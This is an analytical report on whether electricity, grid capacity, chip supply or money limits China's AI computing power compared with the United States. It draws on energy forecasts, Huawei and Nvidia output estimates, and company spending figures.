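China's National Energy Administration estimates that the country's computing centres used 170 billion kWh in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Zhao and colleagues give 196 billion. These figures equal average draws of about 19 and 22 GW, and both are below 2% of national consumption.

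American data centres used about 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure cited in Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*. Chinese data centres in 2025 therefore used about as much electricity as American ones had a year earlier, even though China makes only a few per cent as much AI computing power. The amount of electricity going into data centres doesn't explain the gap between the two countries in AI.

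Forecasts for China differ by a factor of three:

| Forecaster | Year | Billion kWh | Average draw | Share of China's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, in 2025 | 2035 | 400 | 46 GW | 3.2% |
| BloombergNEF, in 2026 | 2030 | – | – | 2% |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 2030 | 500 | 57 GW | About 4% |
| The same, if AI growth is explosive | 2030 | 700 | 80 GW | Up to 5.3% |
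| Wood Mackenzie | 2030 | 774 | 88 GW | 6% |
| National Energy Administration | 2030 | 800 | 91 GW | About 6% |

The older BloombergNEF forecast comes from Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* (2025). The Chinese academy's two forecasts come from Zhao and colleagues, and Wood Mackenzie's from China Daily.

Forecasters seem to count different things. According to China's statistics, "internet data services" used 49.4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. That is equivalent to about 100 billion kWh a year, far below either estimate for all computing centres in 2025.

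The highest forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the global total. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), expects all the world's data centres to use 950 billion kWh in 2030. The Chinese authority's forecast of 800 billion and Lawrence Berkeley's forecast of 649 billion for the United States already add up to about 1,450 billion, so at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong or count something different.

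Still, China could supply even the highest figure. Going from 170 to 800 billion kWh in five years would add about 126 billion kWh a year, a quarter of the amount by which China's electricity consumption already grows annually. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for only 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States.

### The power that a year of Ascends needs

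An Ascend chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, so it draws less than 1 kilowatt. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so 2 kilowatts per chip is a safe upper estimate.

A test in Shanghai suggests the real figure may be lower. In December 2025, the local grid company and China Telecom moved AI tasks from 104 processors in Shanghai to a data centre in Fujian province. This cut demand in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts, or about half a kilowatt per processor. However, the processors may not have been Ascends, and idle machines still use some electricity.

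Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

1,500,000 × 2 kW = 3 GW

3 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 26 billion kWh a year

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the total would be about 2.3 GW. Even the higher figure is 0.25% of China's 2025 generation, and national consumption grows by that much in less than three weeks.

Adding every other AI chip sold in China doesn't change the result. IDC counted about 2 million, including Nvidia's, in the first half of 2026. If companies ship 4 million in the full year and each draws 2 kilowatts, they will need 8 GW, or about 0.7% of China's electricity generation.

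The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the highest forecasts for 2030. To reach Wood Mackenzie's 774 billion kWh, Chinese data centres would have to draw about 66 GW more than they do now. That is enough for 33 million chips at 2 kilowatts each, or 6.6 million a year for five years. Later chips will probably use more power, and ordinary servers will take some of it, so the number of chips would be lower. But the forecast still depends partly on how many chips the data centres can get, and if chips stay scarce, they will use less electricity than forecast.

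### Getting power to the right place

A national electricity surplus does not guarantee power in the town where a company wants to build. Grid operators have to match supply and demand every second, and a substation can carry only a limited amount of power at once. Wang Zesen, at a research institute of the grid company in northern Hebei, told Zhao and colleagues that instantaneous power is the core issue once a data centre connects to the grid.

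Data centres are already straining the grid in several places. In Datong, an old coal-mining centre, computing used more than 6 billion kWh in 2025, up about 40% in a year and more than the local coal industry used. It now makes up 26.2% of the local grid's load. Data centres use nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. In the Gui'an area of Guizhou, the authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the grid's capacity.

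Substations take much longer to build than data centres. Zhao and colleagues give three to five years for a substation and 8 to 24 months for a large computing centre. Wang told Yicai Global that a data centre that needs a connection at 220 kilovolts or more must wait at least three to five years for it.

David Fishman of The Lantau Group, a consultancy in Shanghai, disagrees. He told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". Both men could be right, because Wang was talking about very large sites that need new substations, while smaller ones can use existing lines. Wang also works for a grid company, which has reason to stress how difficult its job is.

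China's shortage of chips makes the problem of powering large sites less serious. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 1 GW data centre would hold 500,000 Ascends, so all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would fill only three such centres. Companies can spread the chips over dozens of smaller sites, as long as no single laboratory needs a huge number in one place. A few delayed substations might hold up the largest training projects but would hardly affect China's total computing power.

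Some existing data centres also have room. Zhao and colleagues report that some centres reach 80% utilisation immediately while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. Low utilisation could mean a lack of chips or customers, but either would suggest that electricity is not the main problem. But not every half-empty building can take AI chips. Yicai Global reports that the power a single rack of equipment needs is rising from tens of kilowatts or less to as much as a megawatt, far more than an older building can supply or cool.

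### Sudden swings in demand

AI chips can also disturb a local grid because their power draw can change within a thousandth of a second. Zhao and colleagues say that demand from a gigawatt-scale centre could jump by 10 megawatts, or 1% of its total. The IEA says that server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. If that applied to a whole gigawatt site, the grid would have to absorb changes of more than 500 megawatts. The two figures may differ partly because they measure swings over different lengths of time.

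Such swings are risky in northern Hebei, where renewable sources, whose output also varies, make up more than 81% of generating capacity. In the United States, a storm in northern Virginia caused a small voltage disturbance in July 2024, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand in seconds, which pushed its frequency dangerously high.

Batteries can smooth the swings, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Operators can also reduce demand when the grid is short. Yicai Global reported that 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed more than 100 megawatts in about ten minutes in August 2026, which is useful in an emergency but small beside a whole region's demand. Experts at an industry forum in May said China was still in the early stages of coordinating computing with electricity, according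 to Caixin's *China’s AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026).

### Customers in the east, power in the west

Most of China's internet users and technology companies are near the east coast, while much of its spare wind and solar power is in the west. So in 2022, the government launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It created eight national computing hubs and encouraged companies to put new data centres in the west.

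An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending training data from east to west over a network might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. Zhao and colleagues also think moving inference, the work of answering users, out of the east is nearly impossible because people expect instant replies.

Neither objection seems very strong for the kinds of AI that need the most chips. Shipping data by truck on hard drives adds a few days to a training project that lasts months. For inference, data takes 4.2 milliseconds to travel between Beijing and Ulanqab, a computing hub 300 kilometres away in Inner Mongolia. Chatbots usually take seconds to finish an answer, so users wouldn't notice a delay several times as long. Distance matters more for high-frequency trading and for services that send large amounts of video, where the cost of network capacity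 can cancel out the savings on electricity.

China can also bring the electricity to the data centres. State Grid, the country's largest utility, plans to spend 4 trillion yuan ($574 billion) on the grid by 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to Antena 3's *Bătălia pentru dominația AI se mută în rețelele electrice*, a Romanian news report. Most of the main investments will go to the west, which has surplus electricity but too few lines to carry it away. Planned grid spending by all companies exceeds 5 trillion yuan, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale*.

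### Surplus wind, surplus sun and coal

The government's energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as a way to use up renewable electricity. The previous plan listed data centres as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing power as demand to fit into the electricity system (Damien Ma, 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*). The new plan also introduces "green direct connection", which links a wind or solar farm straight to a data centre. According to Ma, the biggest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grids also waste a lot of renewable power.

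One example is a group of data centres in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia. The state-owned Datang Group has opened a 500-megawatt solar farm there and plans a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm. The combined project should deliver electricity at 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20% below the local average. Investors' enthusiasm for such projects pushed up shares in Datang International, one of the group's companies, by more than 130% in a month. The company had to warn investors that it had no such projects in operation.

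China has unused renewable power. Grid operators turned away 4.1% of wind generation and 3.2% of solar generation in 2024, and more than 5% of each in 2025, according to IEA figures on the energy-industry site AEA. If wind and solar supply about a fifth of China's electricity, the country wasted more than 100 billion kWh in 2025, about four times what a year's output of Ascend chips would use.

However, this electricity comes mostly when the sun is strong or the wind is high. A company that has paid thousands of dollars for each chip can't afford to leave it idle for half the day, so data centres need batteries or power from the grid for the rest of the time.

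Much of that grid power comes from coal. The IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 predicts that coal will still provide about half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report. New centres in the government's computing hubs are supposed to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. If Beijing enforced that rule hour by hour, the rule could slow construction. If it counts green power over a year, coal plants can keep the chips running at night, with higher emissions but no shortage.

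### Running more chips to make up for weak ones

China's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of work. The easiest systems to compare are Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200 version of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, whose chips are slightly faster than ordinary B200s:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia's 72-chip rack | Huawei's multiple of Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
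| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit petaflops | About 300 | About 180 | 1.7 |
| Power | – | – | Nearly 4 |
| Power per petaflop | – | – | About 2.3 |

Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger across all the AI chips the two companies make in 2026. The average Ascend counts as 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9, though Nvidia's current chips use more power each. If an Nvidia chip needs 3 kilowatts in total and an Ascend needs 2, Nvidia provides 1.3 H100-equivalents per kilowatt and Huawei about 0.3. An Ascend would then use more than four times as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same 8-bit arithmetic.

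China could live with that. To match the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is making in 2026, it would need about 39 million Ascends:

23,000,000 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 39,000,000 chips

39,000,000 × 2 kW = 78 GW

78 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 680 billion kWh a year

This is about 6% of the electricity China generated in 2025, or as much as its consumption normally grows in 16 months. Supplying it would be expensive and would overload some local grids, but China could build the power stations within a few years. Huawei, however, makes 1.5 million Ascend chips a year and would need to make 26 times as many.

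Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. The calculation supports only his point about electricity. China could power that many weak chips, but it would have to make or import them first.

In the three-input formula, electricity sets a far higher limit for China than chips do. If China gave AI a tenth of each year's growth in electricity consumption, the additional 5.7 GW would be enough for 2.85 million new Ascend chips, nearly twice Huawei's output.

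Spare electricity helps China modestly, because companies can add new chips while keeping their old ones running. An American company with a fixed grid connection may instead replace old chips early to make room for more efficient ones. Keeping old chips longer makes better use of those China already has, but it can't make up for a twenty-six-fold difference in new production.

### Electricity subsidies and the price of a chip

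Local governments have made weak chips cheaper to run. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered subsidies that cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, according to Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy*. Data centres that use foreign chips such as Nvidia's don't qualify. The governments introduced the subsidies after technology companies complained about the cost of running less efficient domestic chips.

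Zhongwei's prices allow a rough estimate of what an electricity subsidy is worth. If 0.36 yuan per kWh is 20% below the local average, the average is about 0.45 yuan. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts all year uses about 17,500 kWh, which would cost about 7,900 yuan, or roughly $1,160, at the average price. A 50% subsidy would save about $580 a year per chip.

Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, so a full year of electricity costs about 6% as much as the chip. Huawei's expected revenue implies an average price of only $8,000 per Ascend, which would raise the share to about 15%. Five years of electricity would cost $5,800, nearly three-quarters of that lower price, which helps explain why companies complained.

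An electricity subsidy can lead a company to buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, or to build in Gansu instead of near Shanghai, but it can't increase the number of Ascends in use while Huawei sells every one it can make. Some of the subsidy may go to Huawei, because customers who save on electricity can pay more for the chips.

For the most advanced data centres, the price of electricity matters even less. The IEA puts their construction cost, including computing equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Running 1 kilowatt for a year at Zhongwei's average price costs about $580, little more than 1% of the construction cost. A company with such expensive equipment would pay twice as much for electricity to get it a few months sooner.

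### American chips without power

The case for a Chinese advantage also depends on American companies being unable to switch on their chips. The best direct evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that his company had AI chips it could not use because it lacked the energy to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk's prediction requires this kind of shortage, but Nadella's remark concerned only Microsoft and did not show how common the problem was.

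Samantha Gross, who studies energy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that the availability of power rather than chips now determines how fast American AI developers can move. Some utilities have told data centres they will have to wait years for a connection. BloombergNEF warns of electricity shortfalls in some American markets by 2030.

Buyers wait two to three years for a new transformer and five for a gas turbine, according to currentclimatedp's energy newsletter, *The IEA Weighs in*. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China, a professor in Singapore told The Straits Times.

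But American companies can't get enough chips either, as CNAS noted. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Its World Energy Outlook lists chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Whether a company is short of chips or power may depend on the state it is in. One in Virginia, for example, may have chips but no power to run them.

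Developers have also managed to power a great deal of equipment. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites worldwide by satellite. It estimates that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports. Planned projects in northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can provide, but the IEA does not expect companies to build them all. Counting every proposed project would therefore overstate how many finished chips will lack electricity.

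### Building power stations beside data centres

Many American developers plan to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. By August 2026, companies had proposed about 180 GW of new American gas plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, partly because turbines had become so expensive.

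Most of these plants don't exist yet. Developers have proposed building 70 GW of capacity at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power could be running by 2030. It doubts that building on-site power is always faster than waiting for a grid connection, because turbine makers can't keep up with orders.

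On-site power is also wasteful, because a data centre with no grid connection has to keep running when a turbine breaks down or its chips suddenly draw more power. The IEA calculates that developers must therefore build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

Companies can afford this waste. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station, so extra gas turbines would add little to the total bill. Paying more doesn't always get turbines delivered sooner, but with money American companies have more ways around a power shortage than Chinese companies have around a chip shortage.

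### How bad an American shortage would have to be

American companies would have to leave almost all of their new chips idle to lose their lead. Epoch AI's figures give Nvidia about 26 times as much new computing power as Huawei in 2026. The table shows how that lead would shrink if buyers couldn't power some of Nvidia's chips, while Huawei's customers switched on every Ascend:

| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output without power | Nvidia's remaining lead over Huawei |
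|---|---|
| None | 26 times |
| 20% | 21 times |
| 50% | 13 times |
| 90% | 2.6 times |
| 96% | None |

In April 2025, the IEA estimated that strain on grids put nearly 20% of planned data centres worldwide at risk of delay, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Ръстът на центровете за данни означава повече електроцентрали на газ и въглища* (Investor.bg). If a fifth of Nvidia's chips stood idle as a result, its lead would still be about twenty-one-fold. Including China's other chip companies narrows the gap, but more than 90% of Nvidia's output would still have to go unused before the Chinese companies together matched the rest.

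At 1.3 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, Nvidia's chips would need only about 0.7 GW to match everything Huawei makes in 2026. The United States would fall behind only if it could not find enough new power in a year for one large data centre. The on-site power plants already under construction could run five or six times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year, even after allowing for the extra capacity such plants need.

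Electricity could matter more later if China makes many more chips. But even in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. For Huawei to catch up, American companies would need to leave 82% to 88% of Nvidia's 2028 output idle. They could instead send chips to other countries with spare power. Both American and Chinese companies are already building data centres in South-East Asia.

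A delay in getting power usually postpones the use of a chip instead of preventing it. If every new American chip had to wait a year for power, the United States would in effect run a year behind its own chip supply. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, so the United States would still be ahead, though by less than its chip purchases suggest.

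## Whether money limits the making or the buying of chips

Money could limit China's computing power if chipmakers couldn't afford to build factories, or if technology companies couldn't afford chips and the data centres that house them. In 2026, a worldwide shortage of memory chips has made China's memory makers rich, but heavy spending on AI has used up the spare cash of some chip buyers.

### The chipmakers' profits

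CXMT, which Huawei needs for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A year earlier it had lost 5.28 billion yuan. It listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July, which gave it another way to raise money.

These profits are large compared with the cost of what CXMT is building. Its Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan, which is about as much profit as CXMT made each month in the third quarter.

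YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, is also very profitable. It made 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter and applied in August to list its shares. It plans to use about half of its third factory for DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks.

SMIC has less to spend than CXMT. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, Global Times reports, but its profit was only $428 million, about a nineteenth of CXMT's. SMIC probably could not pay for a fast expansion from its profits, so it relies more on investors and the state.

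China's finance ministry and big state banks set up the third phase of the national chip fund in 2024, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $50 billion. The fund has to spread this over many companies and years, but it is big enough that a shortage of a few billion dollars is unlikely to stop a promising factory from being built.

### What more money could buy

Chipmakers do not appear to be short of money. If they were, some would probably have stopped building. The closest case is CXMT's second factory in Beijing, which is still in funding talks. But CXMT is going ahead with new factories in Shanghai and Hefei, so the talks look more like negotiation over who pays than a lack of funds.

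Two smaller projects are also unfinished: XMC's HBM line and a memory factory in Shenzhen owned by SwaySure, which has state investors. A lack of money might explain the delays, but so might missing equipment or poor yields.

CXMT is a better test, because it has plenty of money and still can't make HBM in volume. Its engineers have to raise the share of stacks that work. Money pays for more attempts but doesn't guarantee success, and the engineers lack some of the tools that foreign rivals use.

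More money could, however, change what CXMT makes. Ordinary memory is so profitable that the company has little reason to switch wafers to HBM. A rough calculation shows what it would cost to change its mind. CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, and its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month:

118.7 billion yuan ÷ 900,000 wafers ≈ 132,000 yuan per wafer

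If CXMT used 30,000 wafers a month for HBM, the rate SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of 2026, it would give up ordinary memory worth about 47 billion yuan ($7 billion) a year. That is the most it could lose in sales, because the HBM would bring in some money too.

The government or Huawei's customers could afford to cover this loss. A subsidy would increase the supply of HBM even at today's poor yields, as long as CXMT had enough of the special equipment for making and stacking the dies. So money can affect chip production, but mainly by changing what factories make, and much less by speeding up the building of new ones.

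### What Chinese technology companies spend

The buyers' budgets are growing very fast. The credit-rating agency Moody's compared the largest Chinese and American cloud companies in *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026). It expects capital expenditure by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). Moody's expects six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

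American companies will therefore spend 5.6 times as much as Chinese ones in 2026 and about six times as much in 2027. The investment firm Capital Group puts the 2026 ratio at 6.7, down from 7.5 in 2025. Both estimates include spending unrelated to AI.

Forecasters did not expect the Chinese increase. Late in 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026). In May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance alone was discussing a budget of up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending. The company planned to pay for much of this from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion.

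Moody's cites the ByteDance plan. If Moody's $140 billion total includes the whole plan, half the total depends on a budget that ByteDance was still discussing in May. But the other companies' published results also show spending rising sharply, from a combined 64.7 billion yuan at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the first quarter of 2026 to 131.9 billion in the second.

The Chinese state may add to this spending. It launched a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies in 2025, and in 2026 it was reportedly considering a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan in a national network of AI data centres over five years. That would be roughly $60 billion a year, or more than 40% of what Moody's expects the technology companies to spend in 2026. The government has not settled the details. If the supply of chips stayed the same, much of the money would only raise chip prices.

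Start-ups are in a much weaker position. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited by Lee, an editor at the business news site Bamboo Works. This 23-fold gap is much wider than the gap in capital expenditure. But it overstates the difference in money for computing, because the figures exclude what big companies such as ByteDance spend from their own funds and much of what the state provides.

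Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter. Money could easily be the limit for a Chinese start-up that wants to rent thousands of chips for months, even while Tencent and ByteDance are short of chips.

### Why American companies can raise more

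American cloud companies earn much larger profits than Chinese ones. They sell computing and software worldwide, while the Chinese companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs. Few Chinese users pay for chatbots, and AI companies there have cut prices to compete.

Alibaba's results show how this limits a company. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure rose by 75% to 67.7 billion yuan, and its net profit fell by 75%. Its main shopping business is growing slowly, and it has been spending heavily to win fast-delivery customers.

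Chinese companies also find it harder than American ones to raise money from investors. According to a summary by Caixin Global (2026), Moody's says this is because investors put a lower value on each dollar of Chinese companies' earnings, which makes it expensive for them to sell new shares, and because the American corporate bond market is much deeper.

In August 2026, Alibaba sold new shares worth about $10.2 billion to pay for AI. cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* reports that by November the company was worth about $200 billion, less than half its value a year or so earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced a plan in mid-2026 to raise up to $85 billion from investors, according to NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！科技巨頭明年豪砸1兆美元 走向「重資產時代」* (2026). To raise that much, Alibaba would have to sell new shares worth more than 40% of its November value.

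American companies don't pay for everything out of profits either. In November, Moody's put the six companies' capital expenditure for 2026 at about $800 billion, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, according to UDN's *科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元！穆迪示警貸款機構風險升高*. The companies have also promised about $1 trillion in rent for data centres that they don't occupy yet. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest cloud companies in both 2026 and 2027, meaning that they would spend more cash on long-lived assets than their businesses bring in. The American advantage therefore depends partly on lenders and would shrink if they lost confidence in AI.

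Chinese companies get more data-centre building for their money. Moody's says that data-centre buildings and cooling cost significantly less per megawatt in China, and local governments help with land, tax breaks and quick approvals. China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and the United States had 52, according to the IEA. The United States therefore had less than twice China's capacity, a much smaller gap than in spending. China has more trouble equipping the buildings, and Moody's calls access to advanced hardware the country's biggest constraint.

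### What all of Huawei's chips would cost

Huawei's output is small enough for Chinese companies to buy all of it. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and each one costs that much, then:

1,500,000 × $20,000 = $30 billion

That is about a fifth of the $140 billion that Moody's expects Chinese technology companies to spend.

Huawei's prices in September 2026 lead to almost the same total. According to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a 950PR card sold for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) and a 910C for more than 110,000 ($16,000). For the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 ($37,000). With Epoch AI's production figures:

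| Chip | Expected output in 2026 | Price in yuan | Total in billions of yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 80,000 | 60 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 110,000 | 47 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 250,000 | 80 |
| All three | 1,500,000 | – | 187 |

The total is about $28 billion. Epoch AI's $20,000 is therefore too low for a 950DT but about right for the average Ascend.

These prices may also explain why Huawei expects only about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000. At those prices, a year's output of the two chips would have sold for 84 billion yuan, or roughly $12 billion. Huawei may have based its forecast on these earlier prices and left out the 950DT, which reaches customers only at the end of the year.

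A chip is no use without a server, a network and a building. If these cost as much as the chip, each Ascend needs about $40,000:

| Ascends bought in one year | Chips alone | With servers and buildings | Compared with $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (Huawei's expected output) | $30 billion | $60 billion | 43% |
| 3.5 million | $70 billion | $140 billion | 100% |
| 39 million (to match Nvidia's output) | $780 billion | $1.56 trillion | 11 times |

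In the three-input formula, the money limit is therefore more than twice as high as the chip limit if companies buy only from Huawei, but they also buy from other makers. IDC's half-year count suggests a total of about 4 million AI chips of all makes for 2026. At $40,000 each, they would cost $160 billion, slightly more than the technology companies' whole budget.

The real cost must be lower, because many of those chips are small and cheap, and telecoms companies and local governments buy some of them with their own money. But if Huawei doubled its output and kept its prices the same, some buyers might run short of money.

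Money would stop China from matching the United States with Ascend chips. China could supply the electricity for 39 million of them within a few years, but the chips alone would cost about as much as the six American companies spend in total. Even at $8,000 each, the average that Huawei's revenue forecast implies, they would cost $312 billion, more than twice the Chinese companies' budgets. The supply of chips is the limit now, but if China somehow solved that problem, money would probably become the limit before electricity did.

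### The gap in spending and the gap in output

American companies spend 5.6 times as much as Chinese ones. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, and 11 to 20 times as much as the whole Chinese chip industry. Because the first figure measures spending and the others measure output, comparing them doesn't show how much of the output gap comes from money and how much from poor chips.

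Moody's adds up what companies in each country spend, wherever their chips come from, while Epoch AI adds up the output of two manufacturers. Chinese companies spend part of their budgets on Nvidia chips, which count towards Nvidia's output, as do the chips Nvidia sells to customers in Europe and the Middle East. The American companies' budgets also pay for chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

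If a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei. At $37,000, it buys about six times as much. A Chinese company that increased its budget by half in the summer of 2026 might not have got any more 950DTs. It does, however, pay less for its building and staff than an American company.

Capital expenditure also leaves out the cost of renting chips. A company that rents chips in another company's data centre records the rent as an operating expense, so it can gain a lot of computing power while its capital expenditure hardly changes.

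The comparison is still useful as a rough check. If a lack of money were the whole problem, China's share of computing power should be close to its share of spending. By every estimate, Chinese industry's output lags further behind than China's spending does, and Chinese companies probably wouldn't pay Huawei's prices if they could freely buy Nvidia's chips instead.

### Signs that chips are scarce

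Rising prices are the clearest sign. Over about two months in the summer of 2026, Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50%, depending on the contract. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices by similar amounts.

The rising cost of HBM explains part of this, but a company can pass on higher costs only if its customers are willing to pay. If Chinese buyers had been reluctant, Huawei would have had to accept a smaller profit or sell fewer chips.

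The 910C's price rose by more than a fifth between January and September, even though its replacement is already on sale and old chips normally get cheaper.

Suppliers have also had to choose between customers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026 and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself. ByteDance also buys from Huawei and Cambricon, so it seems to be buying whatever chips it can get from any supplier.

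Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan, or nearly $13 billion, for computing power in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than Huawei expects to earn from AI chips all year. Tencent's free cash flow that quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Some of the money may have gone on rented capacity. Either way, the size of the prepayments suggests that computing power is hard to get, since buyers rarely pay so much up front for something they can easily get later.

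### Signs that demand is weak

The evidence on the other side is older and mostly concerns different buyers. Reports in 2025 described new data centres standing idle, and some of the centres that Zhao and colleagues describe were still mostly unused in 2026. Many local governments had encouraged construction without knowing who would use the buildings. An empty data centre in a remote province is weak evidence about whether ByteDance has enough chips, especially if the centre has old chips that are hard to program.

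The low returns on AI are a more serious objection. Lee warns that the state can fund data centres but can't make customers pay for what the centres produce. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says that AI products will bring in users first, then revenue and finally profit, but that nobody knows when the profit will come, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

InnoLight, a Chinese maker of the optical modules that connect chips in data centres, more than tripled its revenue from abroad in the first half of 2026. Its revenue from mainland China rose by only 7.7% and made up about a twentieth of the total. Lee takes this as a sign of weak Chinese demand, but the figures fit a chip shortage equally well. A country short of AI chips needs fewer modules to connect them, and Chinese buyers may get theirs from other suppliers.

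Use of AI is growing. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, has more than 10 million daily users and processes over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is about 10 million tokens per user, far more than anyone could read, because an agent reads and writes a lot of text while working on a task. If agents become popular, China will need many more chips, even if few people pay much for the service.

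Alibaba (2026) reports that recurring cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 67% in the third quarter, largely because of AI, and that customers paid more in advance. For the biggest companies in 2026, the signs of scarcity are therefore much stronger than those of weak demand. Many smaller companies and local governments probably have idle equipment, but it is often unsuitable and poorly located.

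### Whether low spending caused the shortage

Jinduan blames the Chinese companies themselves for falling behind. Its best evidence is that they spent little before 2026, even though they had money and could still legally buy some foreign chips.

From 2020 to 2024, four American companies spent 5.36 trillion yuan on capital expenditure and seven Chinese companies spent 630 billion, according to ChinAI. If the Chinese companies had spent one yuan for every six the American companies spent throughout that period, as they did in 2020, they would have spent about 890 billion yuan. The extra 260 billion yuan, or roughly $37 billion, would have paid for about 900,000 more AI chips at $40,000 for each chip with its server and building.

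The extra chips would have added about a fifth to the stock that CSIS projected for the end of 2025. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all the money would have been spent on AI and that Nvidia would have had the chips to sell. Low spending therefore reduced China's stock of chips, but not nearly enough to explain how far behind the country is.

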